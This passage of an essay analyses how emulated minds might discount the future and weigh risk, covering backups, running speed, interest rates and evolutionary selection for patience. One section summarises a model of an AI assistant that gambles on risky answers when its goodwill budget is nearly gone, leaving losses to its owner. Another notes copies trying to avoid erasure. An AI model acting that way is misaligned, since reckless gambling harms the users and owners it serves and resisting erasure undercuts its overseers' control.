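Uncertainty also raises the value of remaining life, V. With δ at 2%, V rises only from 25 to about 30 years, but with δ at zero it has no limit, even though the average hazard is still 2%. A perfectly patient mind could therefore become extremely cautious just because it couldn't rule out being very safe, even if it didn't believe it was safe.

A mind unsure of its deletion rate might also look present-biased. Suppose k is 25% a year. Like the hyperbolic chooser described earlier, the mind takes £100 now over £120 next year, but plans to wait for the £120 when the same choice is ten years off. Unlike that chooser, it still waits when the ten years are up. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that a chooser who has survived in the meantime should lower its estimate of the hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*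 (2022) gives the updating rule, which here makes the new estimate k ÷ (1 + kt), or 7.1% after ten years. The £120 due next year is then worth £112, more than the £100 available immediately.

Halevy (2005) proves in *Diminishing Impatience* that a chooser who updates beliefs correctly can grow less impatient over longer delays and still keep to its plans, as long as its pure time preference is constant. One round of questions therefore can't distinguish a weak will from an unknown hazard, so an experimenter would have to ask again later.

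The test is more complicated for software minds, because a mind that is reset loses its memory of having survived. Unless somebody tells it how long it has been running, its estimate returns to 25% and it takes the £100. Copies could help it learn faster. If a thousand copies each independently faced the same hazard, counting the survivors after a year would give a fairly good estimate of that hazard, and the apparent present bias should disappear.

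### Running out of resources

A mind that pays for its own hosting can gamble its way into or out of bankruptcy, so its hazard depends on its choices, unlike the hazard discussed so far. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that simply maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Gains and losses change the agent's budget, and it stops for good when the budget reaches zero. The paper illustrates the model with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The last column of the table applies when the assistant has 10 points of goodwill and one round left.

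| Action | Possible results | Average result | Average with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, but an assistant with only 10 points can't lose more than 10. It loses no more in the disaster than in an ordinary failure, so it chooses the very detailed answer, which has the best chance of success.

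A long future reverses this choice. If the assistant expects a thousand more rounds worth about 7 points each, a 10% chance of ending the conversation now means an expected loss of about 700 points. Asking for more detail gives up only about 7 points in the current round, and after eleven such rounds the budget is large enough to survive one bad moderate answer. Once the budget is so large that running out is no longer a concern, the assistant picks the option with the highest average score.

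The threat of running out of resources can therefore push a mind toward either caution or risk. A mind with thin savings and decades of possible life ahead should be careful, but one whose hosting contract ends on Friday, with no money to renew it, should gamble whatever it has left, even if it could in principle live forever. Its creditors or owner would bear any losses beyond that. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a heavier penalty for disaster would not deter such an agent from gambling, because it will not be around to suffer it, whereas a bigger reward for the safe action can. Their agents know all the odds, calculate perfectly, and can run out of only one resource, so a frightened emulation might behave quite differently.

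### Boredom, postponement and short views

The formula for V also assumes that each year stays as good as the last. The philosopher Bernard Williams disputed this in a 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, which comes from a play by Karel Čapek. The character it is named after has taken an elixir and been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and emotionally cold, and she refuses another dose. Williams argued that anyone with a settled character would eventually run out of the desires that give a reason to go on living. Someone whose character changed enough to acquire new desires might avoid boredom, but it would then be unclear why the original person should look forward to that life.

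If Williams is right, the far future gives a mind less reason for either patience or caution than the table suggests. If the value of a year falls by 1% annually as boredom sets in, the effect on V is the same as an extra 1% of discounting. Even a perfectly patient and perfectly safe mind would then value its endless life at only a hundred good years. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that people can enjoy many pleasures, such as music and good food, again and again if they leave enough time in between. His reply seems strong against the claim that everybody must end up bored, but it leaves open how fast a particular mind's enjoyment would fade.

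Another worry is that an endless life would remove the reason to do anything today. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl argued that immortals could put off every action for ever. Postponing a single pleasure for a year reduces its value by a fraction δ + h, about 4% if both rates are 2%. If both are zero, the pleasure loses no value. If it also improves by 2% with each year of waiting, as a holiday might when the savings for it earn interest, a perfectly patient and safe mind would always do better to wait another year, and so would never take the holiday. A mind with a discount rate of 4% would go now, so Frankl's worry applies to perfect patience and safety more than to long life itself.

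Hanson doubts that a long life makes people take a long view. In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers extending human lifespans to make people plan further ahead, and remarks that "even immortals can prioritize the short run". Part of his reason is that long-range planning is difficult. Human organisations handle plans of a few years reasonably well but fail badly at longer ones, and even machine-learning systems selected for a game's final outcome mostly respond to the immediate situation. A mind could therefore care about the distant future without knowing how to plan for it.

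Hanson also blames weak accountability. A failed five-year plan can wreck its author's career, but a fifty-year plan may not fail until its author has had a long and comfortable one. Open-ended life might help, since the planner would still be around to take the blame. For a world of emulations, though, Hanson proposes giving control of long-term choices to slower ems, which he expects to take longer views naturally.

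## The case that emulations would keep human preferences

The arguments from backups and from open-ended life both depend on a mind working out its chances of survival and acting on them. People often don't do this. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safer than driving and still grip the armrest at take-off. An emulation of that passenger would probably grip the armrest too, even if it had been backed up that morning, because the scan would have copied whatever produces the fear as well as the knowledge that flying is safer.

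### What a copied brain brings with it

Hanson compared making an upload to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. The engineers must understand synapses and cells well enough to imitate them, but they don't need to know how these produce a mind. They couldn't leave out impatience because they wouldn't know where to find it. In *The Age of Em*, an emulation therefore has the "same mental habits and styles" as the person it came from.

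The argument for inherited preferences is that human choices about delay and danger depend on physical processes in the brain, which a faithful emulation reproduces. In people, a change of belief often leaves the impulse unchanged, so an emulation that learns it has a backup could believe it will survive an accident and still dread one.

Brain research gives this some support. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found in 2007 that activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, two areas involved in valuing rewards, tracked how much each volunteer valued a delayed sum of money. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control. Their volunteers then chose immediate money over larger, later sums more often, although their ratings of the sums did not change.

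A person's fear can also fail to match their beliefs. A patient known as S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that help produce fear, to a rare disease. When researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, she handled a snake and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones, though the staff had told her they weren't safe. She felt no fear despite the warning, the opposite of the nervous passenger's case. These experiments show only that impulses can conflict with beliefs, not how much they would in an emulation, because no participant was told that they could survive their own destruction.

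In the chemical plant example, D is the gap between being alive on ordinary pay and being dead. A worker with a D of 10 needed about £98,000 to take the dangerous job without a backup, and £80,170 with a trusted one. If half of D is fear that the backup does not reduce, the worker still needs about £88,700 with the backup, and an employer offering £80,170 would find few takers.

An emulation that feels no fear might also be faulty. Hanson expected that early models with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide. An emulation that functions well enough to keep a job at the plant is therefore likely to feel fear there too.

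Hanson's own predictions in *The Age of Em* also support this case. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to survive longest, including those that humans share with most mammals. Impatience is probably one of them, since Growiec and Prettner note that it appears across a wide range of animal species. This counts against his prediction that ems will calmly accept the ending of short-lived copies. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) objects that he expects ems to be more rational than humans often are, and that ems who are just human emulations may not want a short life. A reply under the post, apparently Hanson's, says that he is relying on cultural adaptation more than on rationality.

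Even if copies accepted their endings quietly, they might still mind being erased. The review in Reason points out that a copy with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little chance to work out how to avoid erasure.

Emulations would inherit human limits too. Hanson expects their brains to grow inflexible with experience, leaving them unable to compete with younger emulations after a few centuries of experience. On The Jim Rutt Show, he put retirement at roughly one century of experience. An emulation might exist indefinitely, but it would have to plan for a working life only about twice as long as a person's.

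### How much of human impatience mortality could explain

If people were impatient mainly because they might die, an emulation that no longer expected to die might become patient. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) compares mortality rates with measured discount rates. In the simplest biological model, creatures evolve to discount the future at their mortality rate plus their population's growth rate. Human population growth averaged close to zero over 1.8 million years, so the predicted discount rate is close to the mortality rate. The paper puts hunter-gatherer mortality at 1% a year at age 10 and 4% at age 60, and notes that measured discount rates seem higher.

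The mortality figures come from *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007), which compared death records from five hunter-gatherer populations, including the Hadza and the Ache, with records from groups that also farmed or had settled. The yearly risk of death fell to about 1% by age 10, reached about 2% by 40 and doubled again before 60. Gurven and Kaplan say modern groups are an imperfect guide to the past. The ages of older people are also unreliable for some of the groups.

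The ancestral risk of death may have been higher. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) suggests that the Hiwi of Venezuela, who had high levels of violence, may represent Palaeolithic conditions better than the groups researchers usually cite. But in Gurven and Kaplan's data, about 55% of Hiwi fifteen-year-olds lived to 45, compared with an average of 64% for hunter-gatherers. These figures imply a yearly risk of 2.0% instead of 1.5%, a small difference compared with a discount rate of 33%.

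The 33% is a corrected average from *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021), which collected 927 estimates from 56 studies. The simple mean was 80% and the median 37%. Noisy experiments sometimes produce negative or enormous discount rates, and if researchers discard only the negative ones as absurd, the published average will be too high. Averaging only the estimates with enough statistical power gave 33%, and three other corrections gave 28%, 25% and 15%. Matousek and his colleagues chose 33%, the highest of the four, as the most conservative. They also concede that many experiments never offered the choice of a smaller, later sum, so some of the missing negative rates may never have been measured, rather than discarded.

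Other surveys get similar results. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) reports a median of 35% across 43 older studies and 43% across 16 newer ones that allow for present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available immediately.

Economists dispute whether such numbers measure impatience at all. Suppose a volunteer is indifferent between £100 today and £133 in a year. The simplest reading is a discount rate of 33%. But if wellbeing rises with the square root of the payment, the same answer implies a rate of about 15%. If the volunteer instead thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter will never pay, it implies about 20%. Together, the two assumptions reduce it to 4%. Some experimenters correct for the first problem by measuring attitudes to risk separately. Others deal with the second by delaying both payments.

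A volunteer who is short of cash may also take the £100 because the rent is due. Matousek and colleagues think such constraints matter, since people are less patient about health, which they can't borrow or save, than about money. They also find higher discount rates in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and among students than among mixed groups. Paying real money instead of asking about imaginary sums makes no systematic difference.

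The table shows how much of each rate mortality could account for if it simply adds to the other causes of discounting.

| Estimate of the yearly discount rate | Rate | Share from 1% mortality | Share from 4% mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of the experiments | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Highest corrected mean | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Lowest of the four corrected means | 15% | 7% | 27% |
| Typical macroeconomic model | 5% | 20% | 80% |

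Subtracting the full 4% from a rate of 33% leaves 29%. At that rate, £120 next year is worth £93 today, so the emulation would still prefer £100 now. But subtracting 4% from the 5% that macroeconomists use leaves only 1%, which makes the £120 worth nearly £119. The case for inherited impatience is therefore much stronger if the experiments measure real impatience than if the volunteers were mostly distrustful or short of cash.

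Two other findings count against mortality as the main cause. Robson and colleagues observe that younger people are more impatient than their risk of death would justify, while older people, whose risk is higher, are less so. And Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that any delay to an immediate reward cuts its value by about 6% if it is money and 25% if it is something else, before any ordinary discounting. A mortality rate of 4% a year is about 0.01% a day, so the risk of dying can't explain a 25% drop in the value of a treat delayed from today to tomorrow.

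How people perceive time might explain it. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* reports an argument that hyperbolic discounting could arise because felt durations differ from those on the calendar. Suppose a delay of t years feels like ln(1 + 0.25t) ÷ 0.25 years, so that ten years feels like five. A chooser who discounts every felt year at a constant 25% then values a reward at

e^(−0.25 × felt delay) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25t)

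An unknown hazard can produce the same hyperbolic curve. If uncertainty about survival causes an emulation's present bias, telling the emulation its true hazard should remove the bias, but if the bias comes from a copied sense of time, the emulation could know its hazard exactly and remain biased.

### Learning, editing and choosing patient people

People have become more patient before without any change to their brains. In his Overcoming Bias post on long views, Hanson says it took a lot of cultural selection to get human farmers to plan a year ahead and save grain for winter and spring seed. If customs could do that for farmers, they might also teach ems to wait. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Econlib, is more sceptical about how far people change, and finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians entirely recognisable. The two views are compatible,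 since a farmer may badly want to eat the seed corn and still save it.

Fear could also fade. People who repeatedly face something frightening without coming to harm usually become less afraid of it, and an emulation that had been restored several times might too. If each restoration halved the part of the plant worker's fear that is unaffected by having a backup, three restorations would lower the pay the worker needs from £88,700 to about £81,100.

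But a restored emulation doesn't remember the accident. Its backup dates from the night before, so it remembers going to bed and then waking to the news that a machine had crushed it. It has learned that waking from a backup is harmless, but that may do little to reduce its fear of the machine. The instance that faced the machine and could have learned something about it is gone. Emulations might learn more from watching friends return from accidents, or from frightening days on which nothing went wrong.

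Editing emulations would be a more direct way to change their preferences. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. He thinks emulations are more likely to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting than to lose a major human capacity, and impatience looks more like an inclination than a capacity. A commenter on Caplan's review doubts that people could emulate a whole brain without understanding its parts far better than we do now, especially since they would have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on. Hanson himself noted in 1994 that experimenters could rerun crude modifications, equivalent to drugs or even torture, from identical starting points. He did not advocate this, but thought somebody would try it if it worked.

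Removing fear might be harder than S.M.'s lack of fear around snakes suggests. She and two other patients with the same damage panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, so the brain has at least one route to fear that doesn't need the amygdala. An editor who removed all fear would also remove the fear of dangers that a backup can't fix, such as theft of the mind.

The simplest method is to scan unusual people. Caplan points out that employers in Hanson's scenario copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans, and asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, the humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson also expects successful ems to be unusually gritty, conscientious and calm.

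Selecting whom to scan could easily affect emulations' patience more than removing death would. Suppose people's discount rates have a median of 33% and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most patient person in a thousand would then have a rate of about 1.5%. Copies of that person would be very patient even though nobody had changed their preferences. The inheritance argument still holds, but we can't predict an emulation's patience from the human average without knowing whom the employers scanned.

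### Running speed and interest rates

Copies that keep human preferences can still behave differently if they run at a different speed. Hanson observed in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to a fast upload, so it would find investing less attractive than a slower mind with the same values would. If the market pays interest of r per calendar year, a mind running at k times human speed earns r/k per experienced year. The table uses 5% interest with continuous compounding.

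| Running speed | Length of one experienced year | Interest per experienced year | What £100 becomes in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of human speed | 10 years | 50% | £164.87 |
| Human speed | 1 year | 5% | £105.13 |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 0.05% | £100.05 |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 0.005% | Half a penny more |

At a 5% annual return, money doubles in about 14 years, which a mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences as 14,000 years. If a mind lives off a fund, has logarithmic utility and discounts each experienced year at 2%, its best plan is to spend 2% of the fund per experienced year. At human speed, the fund still grows by 3% a year. At 1,000 times human speed, the mind spends 2% every 8.8 hours while the fund earns almost nothing, so half the fund is gone in 13 days. An outside observer would think the mind was a spendthrift, although it discounts each experienced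 year at the same rate as it would at human speed.

To keep its fund intact, the fast mind would need a return of 2% per experienced year, or 2,000% per calendar year. Interest rates might rise part of the way to that level if fast minds also sped up the economy. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain, real interest rates reflect expected growth, among other things. Hanson argued that if faster uploads could grow wealth in proportion to their speed, market rates should rise too, and slower individuals would be much more tempted to save.

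He later estimated that an em economy might double every month. If savings grew at the same rate, a human who put away £1,000 would have about £4.1 million after a year. But the typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so its savings would grow by only about 0.8% per year it experienced. With a time preference of 2%, it would still spend down its savings.

Caplan finds it incredible that the economy would double every month, because zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth. He would be amazed if ems doubled the economy's annual growth rate. With logarithmic utility, an increase in growth from 3% to 6% would raise a 5% interest rate to about 8%. At that rate, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would earn only 0.008% on its savings per experienced year.

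These results assume that impatience depends on experienced time. Some impatience may depend on calendar dates instead, as when somebody wants to be rich by Christmas. An emulation could also avoid experiencing a wait by pausing its computation. If it were offered £133 next year in place of £100 now, it could pause for the year and collect the money after what felt like a moment. It would still risk being destroyed in the meantime, and it would miss a year of wages and of its friends' lives. But even a very impatient emulation could make long-term investments this way without becoming more patient.

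### Slow minds as long-term planners

Running slowly has a similar effect, which supports Hanson's idea that slower ems "would naturally have longer term views". At a tenth of human speed, a time preference of 2% per experienced year becomes 0.2% per calendar year. If we ignore the risk of death, the slow mind values a benefit due in a century at 82% of its full worth, compared with 14% for the same mind at human speed.

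Slowness might also help with the weak accountability that Hanson blames for bad long-term plans. A planner running at a tenth of human speed would experience fifty years as five, and would still be in the job when the results came in.

Slow minds are also cheaper to keep running. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed. If a £50,000 fund pays for hosting indefinitely at human speed, a mind at a tenth of that speed needs only £5,000, while one at 1,000 times human speed needs £50 million. A slow mind can therefore secure its hosting with modest savings, which gives it more reason to expect to see the distant future it is planning for.

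Other dangers don't shrink in this way. Hanson notes that instability in em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees can expect to live. When the planner runs at a tenth of human speed, a 1% yearly risk of destruction is already most of the reason it discounts its own rewards, so slowing down further would hardly make it more patient.

A slow planner would also struggle to keep up with events. At a thousandth of human speed, one day of experience takes 1,000 calendar days, during which an economy that doubled monthly would double 33 times. Such a mind could set general aims, but it would have to rely on faster minds to carry them out and would have little chance to check their work. If long plans fail because the world changes unpredictably, a slow planner faces the same problem as a fast one, with fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

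At the slowest speeds, planning becomes impossible. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest speed at which an em could usefully run, a tenth of a billionth of human speed. Slowing down saves on computing but not on the memory that stores the mind, so it stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. A mind that had run at this rate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Grace remarks that at such rates "immortality looks a lot like dying", because even if the em economy lasted a thousand years, the mind would experience it as about three seconds and then face whatever came next.

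## The case that competition among copies sets patience

Even if every emulation began with the preferences of its human original, the mix of preferences would shift toward patience if patient minds made more copies of themselves or came to own more of the wealth. After enough competition, a typical mind's patience would depend on which preferences had multiplied fastest. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an email list, Hanson (1997) forecast "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Such minds would reproduce by copying themselves and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Hanson contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate science fiction.

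He relied on two papers. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that competition among investors favours those with the least pure time preference. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled how natural selection shapes what each generation saves for the next. Selection favours people who act as if every generation's wellbeing counted equally. Their discount rate then equals the long-run rate of population growth, as Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*. Hansson and Stuart put this discount rate at between zero and a few per cent a year.

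### Half a child and a whole copy

Hanson also reported that sexual reproduction should lead people to discount the future by a factor of two per generation. He credited this to Hansson and Stuart, but their model does not include sexual reproduction. The claim matches the argument Rogers made using a model that does, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994).

Suppose a mother can give up some food today so that her newborn daughter will have more when she reaches her mother's current age. The daughter will then have the same prospects of further children that her mother has today, so each unit of food will do her as much good. But the daughter has only a one-half chance of inheriting a rare gene that makes mothers save, so the gene spreads only if she receives more than twice what her mother gave up. Selection therefore favours mothers who value one unit of food now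 as much as two units a generation later. With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the yearly discount rate is ln 2 ÷ 28.9, or about 2.4%.

If c is the share of the giver's genes that the recipient carries, T the delay in years and n the rate of population growth, Rogers's formula is

discount rate = −ln(c) ÷ T + n

The value of c is one half for a child and 1 for a full copy. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, population growth is the only term left in the discount rate for a full copy. Human population growth was close to zero for most of history, so a mind that reproduced by copying under similar conditions should hardly discount the future at all. Hanson's forecast relies on this reasoning to link copying to patience.

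The same formula applies to gifts to one's own later self, for which c is also 1. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* therefore argues that ageing matters more than sex. Parents give to their children instead of saving for themselves because they will be old when the savings pay out. If so, a mind that didn't age could evolve to be patient even if it reproduced sexually.

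Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argue that Rogers's 2% rate doesn't follow from his assumptions. A 20-year-old mother's newborn reaches her age in 20 years, and savings must grow 3.5% a year to double by then. A 30-year-old mother's newborn takes 30 years, which requires only 2.3%. No single interest rate could therefore leave both mothers indifferent about saving a little more. At any one rate, most mothers would save either nothing for that date or as much as they could. Rogers also leaves out the chance that the daughter dies before she receives anything.

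### Mortality plus population growth

Robson and colleagues begin with a simpler model in which reproduction is asexual and parents give nothing to their children. A creature can have offspring at age one and again at age two, and then dies. It always reaches age one, and reaches age two with probability p. It has resources W, spends x of them on reproduction at age one and keeps the rest for age two. Spending x produces u(x) offspring, and each extra unit of resources adds fewer offspring than the last. The offspring inherit the parent's choice of x.

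Write y(t) for the number of one-year-olds at time t. The number in the next period is

y(t+1) = u(x) × y(t) + p × u(W − x) × y(t−1)

The first term counts the offspring of one-year-olds. The second counts the offspring of two-year-olds, only a fraction p of whom survived to have any. Eventually the population multiplies by the same factor, λ, every period. Putting this into the equation and simplifying gives

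λ = u(x) + (p ÷ λ) × u(W − x)

Selection favours the x that makes λ largest, because lineages that use it outgrow the rest. At that point, moving a little spending from one age to the other no longer changes λ, so the last unit spent at age one must add as many offspring as the last unit spent at age two, once the later ones are multiplied by p ÷ λ. A chooser who valued later offspring at p ÷ λ of present ones would make the same choice. The evolved discount factor is therefore p ÷ λ, and the discount rate is

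−ln(p ÷ λ) = −ln p + ln λ = mortality + population growth

Growth matters because an offspring born now can have λ offspring of its own by the next period, so it takes λ births next period to equal one birth today.

Suppose the number of offspring rises with the square root of the resources spent, and p is 90%. In a population of constant size, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best plan is to spend 55% of the resources at age one. In a richer environment where the population doubles every period, the factor falls to 0.45, and the best plan is to spend 83% at age one. A lineage there that split its resources evenly would multiply by 1.90 per period instead of 2. After a hundred periods, the lineage with the better plan would outnumber it by more than a hundred to one.

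### Why sex may increase patience

In their main model, Robson and colleagues let parents divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sexual reproduction halves the value of each newborn to a parent's genes, so parents keep more for themselves and more of them survive to the next year. Patience depends on how a parent values resources this year relative to resources next year. Newborns are half-related to the parent in both years, so the factor of one half cancels out of that comparison. The parent's lower risk of death still reduces discounting, so sexual reproduction may increase patience, contrary to what Rogers concluded.

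The result is firm for the part of the discount rate that comes from mortality. It also holds for the whole rate if a newborn's chance of survival rises in proportion to the resources it receives. Otherwise, a change in how much newborns benefit from extra resources could offset it.

Copying might then make minds less patient. An emulation that valued a new copy as much as itself might spend less on its own hosting to start more copies, and its higher risk of ending would give it a reason to take rewards early. Which model applies depends on the choice the emulation faces. If it is deciding between spending on itself now and leaving money to a successor, it matters whether the successor is a full copy or half somebody else, as Rogers says. But resemblance shouldn't affect its patience when it is deciding whether to start a successor this year or next, because the successor would resemble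 it equally either way.

### Copies with parts from elsewhere

Hanson's forecast also assumes that exact copying would win out over sexual reproduction. McCluskey (1997), in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a reply on the same list, saw no reason to expect this, because DNA has always been able to reproduce asexually, yet evolution produced sexual reproduction, which takes more resources but adapts better. McCluskey also doubted that parents would always care more about copies. Someone with a thousand copies and one sexually produced child might not value another copy above a second, unique child.

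Hanson replied that two things had changed. Organisms once had few long-term investments apart from children, so the extra patience of asexual reproduction was of little use to them, whereas people can now invest so that their children can have more children later. Sex was also once almost the only way to pass on information about how to build a better organism, but uploads and AIs might adapt without sex by buying and selling designs for their components on a vast scale.

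The reply deals with McCluskey's point about adaptation but creates another difficulty. Steve Witham (1997) objected in the same thread that a mind whose design comes from more than one source is still reproducing sexually in the sense that matters. If a successor contains many bought-in parts, only a share of its design comes from its predecessor. Hanson had similarly argued that an idea with a 10% chance of living on in a future host should evolve to be "even more impatient than genes", which have a 50% chance of living on in each child.

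We can use Rogers's formula to see how much this matters. In the table, c is the share of a mind's design that its successor keeps, and we assume no population growth.

| Share of the design kept | Discount rate if a generation lasts 28.9 years | Discount rate if a generation lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 69% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 230% |

A mind that replaced a tenth of its design every year would evolve to discount the future more than four times as steeply as humans do in Rogers's analysis. Copying leads to great patience in this model only if the copies stay nearly the same for a long time, and minds that trade designs in a competitive market probably wouldn't.

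### An economy that doubles every month

In Hanson's emulation economy, population growth would be the largest term in the formula. The economy doubles every month and wages stay near subsistence, so the number of emulations should grow about as fast as the economy. With no mortality, a unit due next month would be worth half a unit now. Twelve doublings a year give a discount rate of 12 × ln 2, or about 8.32 per clock year. A 1% yearly risk of death would raise it only to 8.33.

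At 1,000 times human speed, that is about 0.83% per experienced year. The evolved emulation is more patient than Rogers's humans in experienced time, but extremely impatient in clock time. An emulation that kept a human discount rate of 2% per experienced year would discount at 2,000% per clock year, more than twice the rate that selection favours, so competition would push it towards greater patience.

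Such growth can't last, since ten years of monthly doubling would multiply the population by about 10³⁶. Robson and colleagues suppose that survival gets harder as a population fills its environment, until growth stops and the rate in the simple model reduces to mortality. Anders Sandberg (1997) suggested that rapid growth and crowding might exist at once in a civilisation spreading through space. Selection would favour rapid expansion at the frontier and careful long-term planners in the crowded core.

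Minds that moved between the two, or lived through the end of the boom, would do badly with a fixed discount rate. Selection might favour minds that recalculate the rate when conditions change. In *On Evolved Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that distant descendants will know, in abstract terms, that they value having more descendants. A mind with that aim would reinvest everything during a boom and plan for the very long term afterwards, without any change in its values.

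### Why markets favour patient investors

In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (2003), Hanson expects, based on a later paper by Blume and Easley, that descendants won't discount future consumption at all. This is consistent with a discount rate of 8.3 a year because the market result concerns only pure time preference, while the 8.3 comes from growth.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) surveys research on which investors survive in a market. If one trader saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else, and is the only one to spread savings according to the true odds, that trader eventually owns everything. Prices then become what they would be if nobody else were trading.

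Suppose two minds with logarithmic utility each own half of a market and hold the same investments. One has a pure time preference of 1% a year and the other 3%, so they spend 1% and 3% of their wealth each year. The patient mind's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster. It owns 88% of the market after 100 years and 99.75% after 300.

These shares don't depend on how fast the economy grows, because growth multiplies both fortunes equally. If the economy doubles every month, the patient mind still comes to own almost everything, and the annual interest rate settles at that mind's 1% discount rate plus about 832% for growth. The mind requires slightly more than two units next month to give up one today, because its other investments will have doubled by then and it will value an extra unit half as much. Even so, it spends only 1% of its wealth a year and reinvests the rest. Hanson remarked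 in 1997 that these models predict growth "as fast as possible", which the patient, careful immortals of science fiction lack.

A patient mind can lose out to a less patient one that has more accurate beliefs. In the simplest version of the model, the survivor is the trader with the lowest sum of pure time preference and a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The penalty is the relative entropy, which measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. In a market where payoffs depend on one fair coin toss a year, a mind that puts the chance of heads at 60% has a penalty of about 2.0% a year. If its time preference is 1%, its total is 3.0%, and it eventually loses everything to a mind with correct beliefs and a time preference of 2%.

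The result assumes that people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley show that where they can't, optimists may bid the price of an asset so high that better-informed traders sensibly save less. The optimists then save more and end up with the wealth.

According to Blume and Easley's *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), selection for accurate beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly. Fast growth can disrupt selection for patience too. The Ramsey formula can be rearranged to give an investor's consumption growth rate as (r − δ) ÷ η, where r is the interest rate and δ is the rate of pure time preference. At an interest rate of 832% a year, a mind with no pure time preference and an η of 2 would increase its consumption at a rate of 416% a year. For a mind with a time preference of 100% a year and an η of 1, the rate would be 732%. The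 second mind comes to own nearly everything despite being much less patient, because the first has less use for extra wealth and spends more of it early.

### How long selection would take

Competition among people over a very long time has not produced very patient investors. In *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, Collins describes how R. A. Fisher, a founder of evolutionary genetics, worked out that time preference should match population growth, but noticed that interest rates are higher. Hanson notes on Overcoming Bias that financial returns have also long stayed well above growth rates. An organisation that cared about the distant future could use such returns to buy influence cheaply, but few seem to do so. Part of the gap may be payment for risk, but Hanson takes it as strong evidence that people neglect the future.

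He considers three explanations. Genes may still control how much people discount, people may be too bad at long-term planning for anyone to trust them with large reserves, or cultures may not yet have found good general ways to plan ahead. He leans towards the third, which implies that selection for patience is real but unfinished. In Overcoming Bias' *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he repeats an earlier prediction that organisations able to plan over long periods will eventually dominate, "if competition continues for long enough".

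Copying could speed up selection for patience. Hanson cites the pattern of families rising from poverty to wealth and falling back within three generations, because those who learn to build wealth don't pass the habit on to their grandchildren. A copy starts out exactly as patient as its original, and an emulation that doesn't age need not leave its fortune to a less patient heir.

Running minds faster would also speed up selection. In the two-investor example, the patient mind takes about 230 years to go from half the market to 99% of it. If both minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, and their time preferences applied to experienced years, this would take 84 days. But selection favors patience measured in clock years, and even the patient mind would discount at 1,000% per clock year. An ordinary human with a time preference of 3% would soon own far more than either mind, unless the fast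 minds kept adding new earnings to their savings. Market selection could therefore leave most of the wealth with humans and slow emulations, while fast emulations did most of the work.

Selection also requires some competitors to be more patient than others. The economist Armen Alchian, whom Blume and Easley quote, compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if every competitor is loafing. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. Competition could fill the world with copies of the most patient of them, but it couldn't increase patience further until experience or editing produced somebody more patient.

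### Who does the selecting

The argument so far assumes that a mind can keep what it earns and decide when to copy itself. If an owner collects the mind's wages, a patient mind accumulates no more wealth than an impatient one. The market then selects among owners, and their patience spreads instead of the mind's. Even a legally free mind may have little to save if, as Hanson expects, wages are close to the cost of hosting.

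Selection among owners doesn't simply reward the pursuit of profit either. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms whose owners want to maximize the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out whatever it holds above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that kept more in reserve would pay its owners less but be more likely to survive.

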